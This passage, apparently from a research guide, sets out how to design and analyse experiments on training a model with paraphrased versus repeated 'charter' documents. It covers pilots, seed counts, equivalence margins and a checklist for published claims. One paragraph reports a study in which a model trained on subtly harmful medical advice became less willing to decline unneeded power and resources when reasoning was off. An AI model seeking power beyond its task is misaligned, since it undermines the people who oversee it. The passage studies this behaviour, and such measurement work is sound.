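The first stage checks the test itself. Baines and colleagues recommend trying a new setup on a public model before paying for full training. In an early version of their task, the charter didn't always determine which crew to choose, and when it didn't, models chose the cheapest. They suggest writing simple test cases in advance to catch such problems. For Article 4, a simple case could be one where the assistant is told about its mistake, has no deadline, and has an easy way to report it. If a model trained on the charter fails even that case, harder ones won't reveal much about its values.

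The second stage is a pilot that compares the repeated originals with the varied paraphrases. The experimenter runs each condition at three exposure counts (3, 10 and 30), with two batch sizes and two seeds, for a total of 24 runs. The pilot shows where a difference might appear and gives rough estimates of the variation between seeds and the benefit of pairing. If the estimated standard deviation is 3 points, the true value could be from about 2.2 to 5.0. At 5.0, the main experiment would need nearly three times as many seeds as at 3, so it's wise to keep some budget in reserve. The experimenter also tunes the learning rate at this stage.

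For the main experiment, the experimenter chooses two settings, for example ten exposures in small batches and ten exposures in large batches of mostly general text. Running seven seeds of each of the three central arms (the original repeated, one paraphrase repeated, and varied paraphrases) at both settings takes 42 runs. The arms with the originals shown once and with unrelated documents can be measured less precisely, so three seeds of each at one setting are enough and add six runs. The whole plan takes 72 runs, plus those for tuning. A third setting would add 21.

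Before running the experiment, the experimenter writes down the main test. For the charter, it could be the difference between varied paraphrases and one repeated paraphrase, measured at the final checkpoint on newly worded questions and averaged over the nine articles. The plan also gives the smallest difference that would matter in practice, here 4 points, and the number of seeds, because adding seeds until the result becomes significant would make false positives more common. Reveron-Fonseca also kept a sealed set of new test maps and opened it only once, after fixing the analysis.

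The main test should use scores instead of a verdict on whether each model "learned" the charter. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiments, about ten paired seeds were enough to detect a 10-point gap in success rates, but a yes-or-no verdict on whether each agent had learned the task would have needed about a hundred. Both models in a pair should run on the same server, because Kaplan found that one unchanged model's scores differed by up to about 3 points between servers.

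If the main question is about behaviour, each setting also needs the reversed-charter arms. With a standard deviation of 3 points and no benefit from pairing, detecting the 1-point effect in the earlier example would take about 70 seeds in each of the four arms. A small laboratory could realistically detect only much larger effects.

Experiments on factual learning can save compute by sharing one training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments inside a single pretraining run by changing 1.8% of the training tokens. They reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies, and in a separate test they found negligible interactions between the experiments. In the same way, the charter experimenter could invent 200 unrelated facts, assign half at random to copies and half to paraphrases, and train one model on all of them.

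The paraphrased facts may also make the copied ones easier to recall, as biographies of "celebrities" did for facts about other people in the experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li. This would hide part of the benefit of paraphrasing. The design also can't test Article 4, because copies and paraphrases would both influence the same model's tendency to report mistakes.

### From scores to a decision

Suppose the main experiment produces these differences, in points, between varied paraphrases and one repeated paraphrase:

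| Seed | Small batches | Large batches, mostly general text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | −2 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 5 | 9 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 6 | −3 |
| Mean | 5 | 1 |
| 95% interval | 2.2 to 7.8 | −1.7 to 3.7 |

Variety helps in small batches, but the gain may be less than the 4 points needed to make it worthwhile. An experimenter with only one pair of runs could have reported a gain of 1 point or 9 points.

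The effect of variety may well be larger in small batches, but seven seeds don't establish it. Subtracting the second column from the first for each seed gives an average of 4 points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 8.6. Only the small-batch interval excludes zero, but that doesn't show that variety helps only in small batches, because it doesn't compare the two effects directly.

The large-batch result shows that the two arms are equivalent within the chosen margin, which is more useful than finding no significant difference. To show equivalence, the experimenter has to choose a margin and show that the difference is smaller. Kaplan uses the 90% interval because the claim involves two tests, one on each side of zero, each at the 5% level. The interval runs from −1.2 to 3.2, within the 4-point margin set beforehand. A developer who plans to mix the charter into a large training run can therefore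 decide against paying for nine paraphrases of each document. Whether to pay for one paraphrase depends on how the repeated paraphrase compares with the repeated original.

A smaller experiment might not have supported that decision. With four unpaired seeds per arm and a measured difference of 0.5 points, the 90% interval would run from about −3.6 to 4.6. The experiment would have detected no difference, but it would not have ruled out a benefit of more than 4 points. Showing that the arms are equivalent within 2 points would take about 20 pairs, assuming the differences have a standard deviation of 3 and the true effect is zero.

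Models that are equivalent on one test may not be equivalent on another. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its score for declining unneeded power and resources was only 1.2 points lower than after training on correct advice (interval −3.2 to 1.4). With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points. If the model can reason, the charter experimenter should therefore test its behaviour with reasoning on and off.

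Nor do more seeds correct a wrong explanation. In Reveron-Fonseca's pilot, an agent with memory beat one without by 17 to 42 points on each of three seeds, which seemed to show the value of memory. In a later experiment, a memory-free agent of the same size came within 3.3 points once it received the time step as input. Most of the advantage had come from being able to keep time. In the charter experiment, the pattern of results across arms and settings helps to narrow down the explanation:

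| Result | Conclusion it allows |
|---|---|
| Gain only after many exposures | Varied wording limits the harm from exact repetition. There is no evidence that it helps when the model sees a text only a few times. |
| Gain only in small batches | The benefit depends on batch size or on having little general text, and may disappear in a developer's full training mixture. |
| Gain only with a strong generator | The quality of the paraphrases matters. The strong generator may add clarity or knowledge, or the weak one may lose statements. |
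| Gain only on similarly worded tests | The paraphrases covered more of the test's wording. The model may not have learned the content any better. |
| Equal gain from one repeated paraphrase | Rewriting helped, and variety added nothing detectable. |
| No gain in any setting | If the intervals fit within the margin, any benefit is too small to matter on these tests. If they don't, the experiment is inconclusive. |

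Each "only" in the table requires a direct comparison like the one between batch sizes.

### A checklist for published claims

Error bars need careful reading because they can mean different things within one paper. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, by Li, Wichers and colleagues, most error bars show one standard error over four training seeds. In the chart of how results change with the amount of finetuning, the bands show variation between tests of a single training run. Even with four seeds, a 95% confidence interval is about three times as wide as the one-standard-error bars.

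1. Did the researchers repeat the original text as often as they presented the paraphrases? Did they also repeat a single paraphrase?
2. Do they report the tokens, optimiser steps and learning-rate schedule for every arm?
3. Did anyone check that the paraphrases kept the statements that the test covers?
4. How many models did they train per arm, and did they draw new paraphrases for any of them?
5. Do the error bars reflect training runs, test questions or repeated answers?
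6. Who wrote the test, and how closely does its wording match the paraphrases?
7. Did the researchers choose the main test and the checkpoint before they saw the results?
8. If the claim is about values, did they test behaviour and include documents with the opposite message?
9. If they report no difference, how large a difference does the interval still allow?
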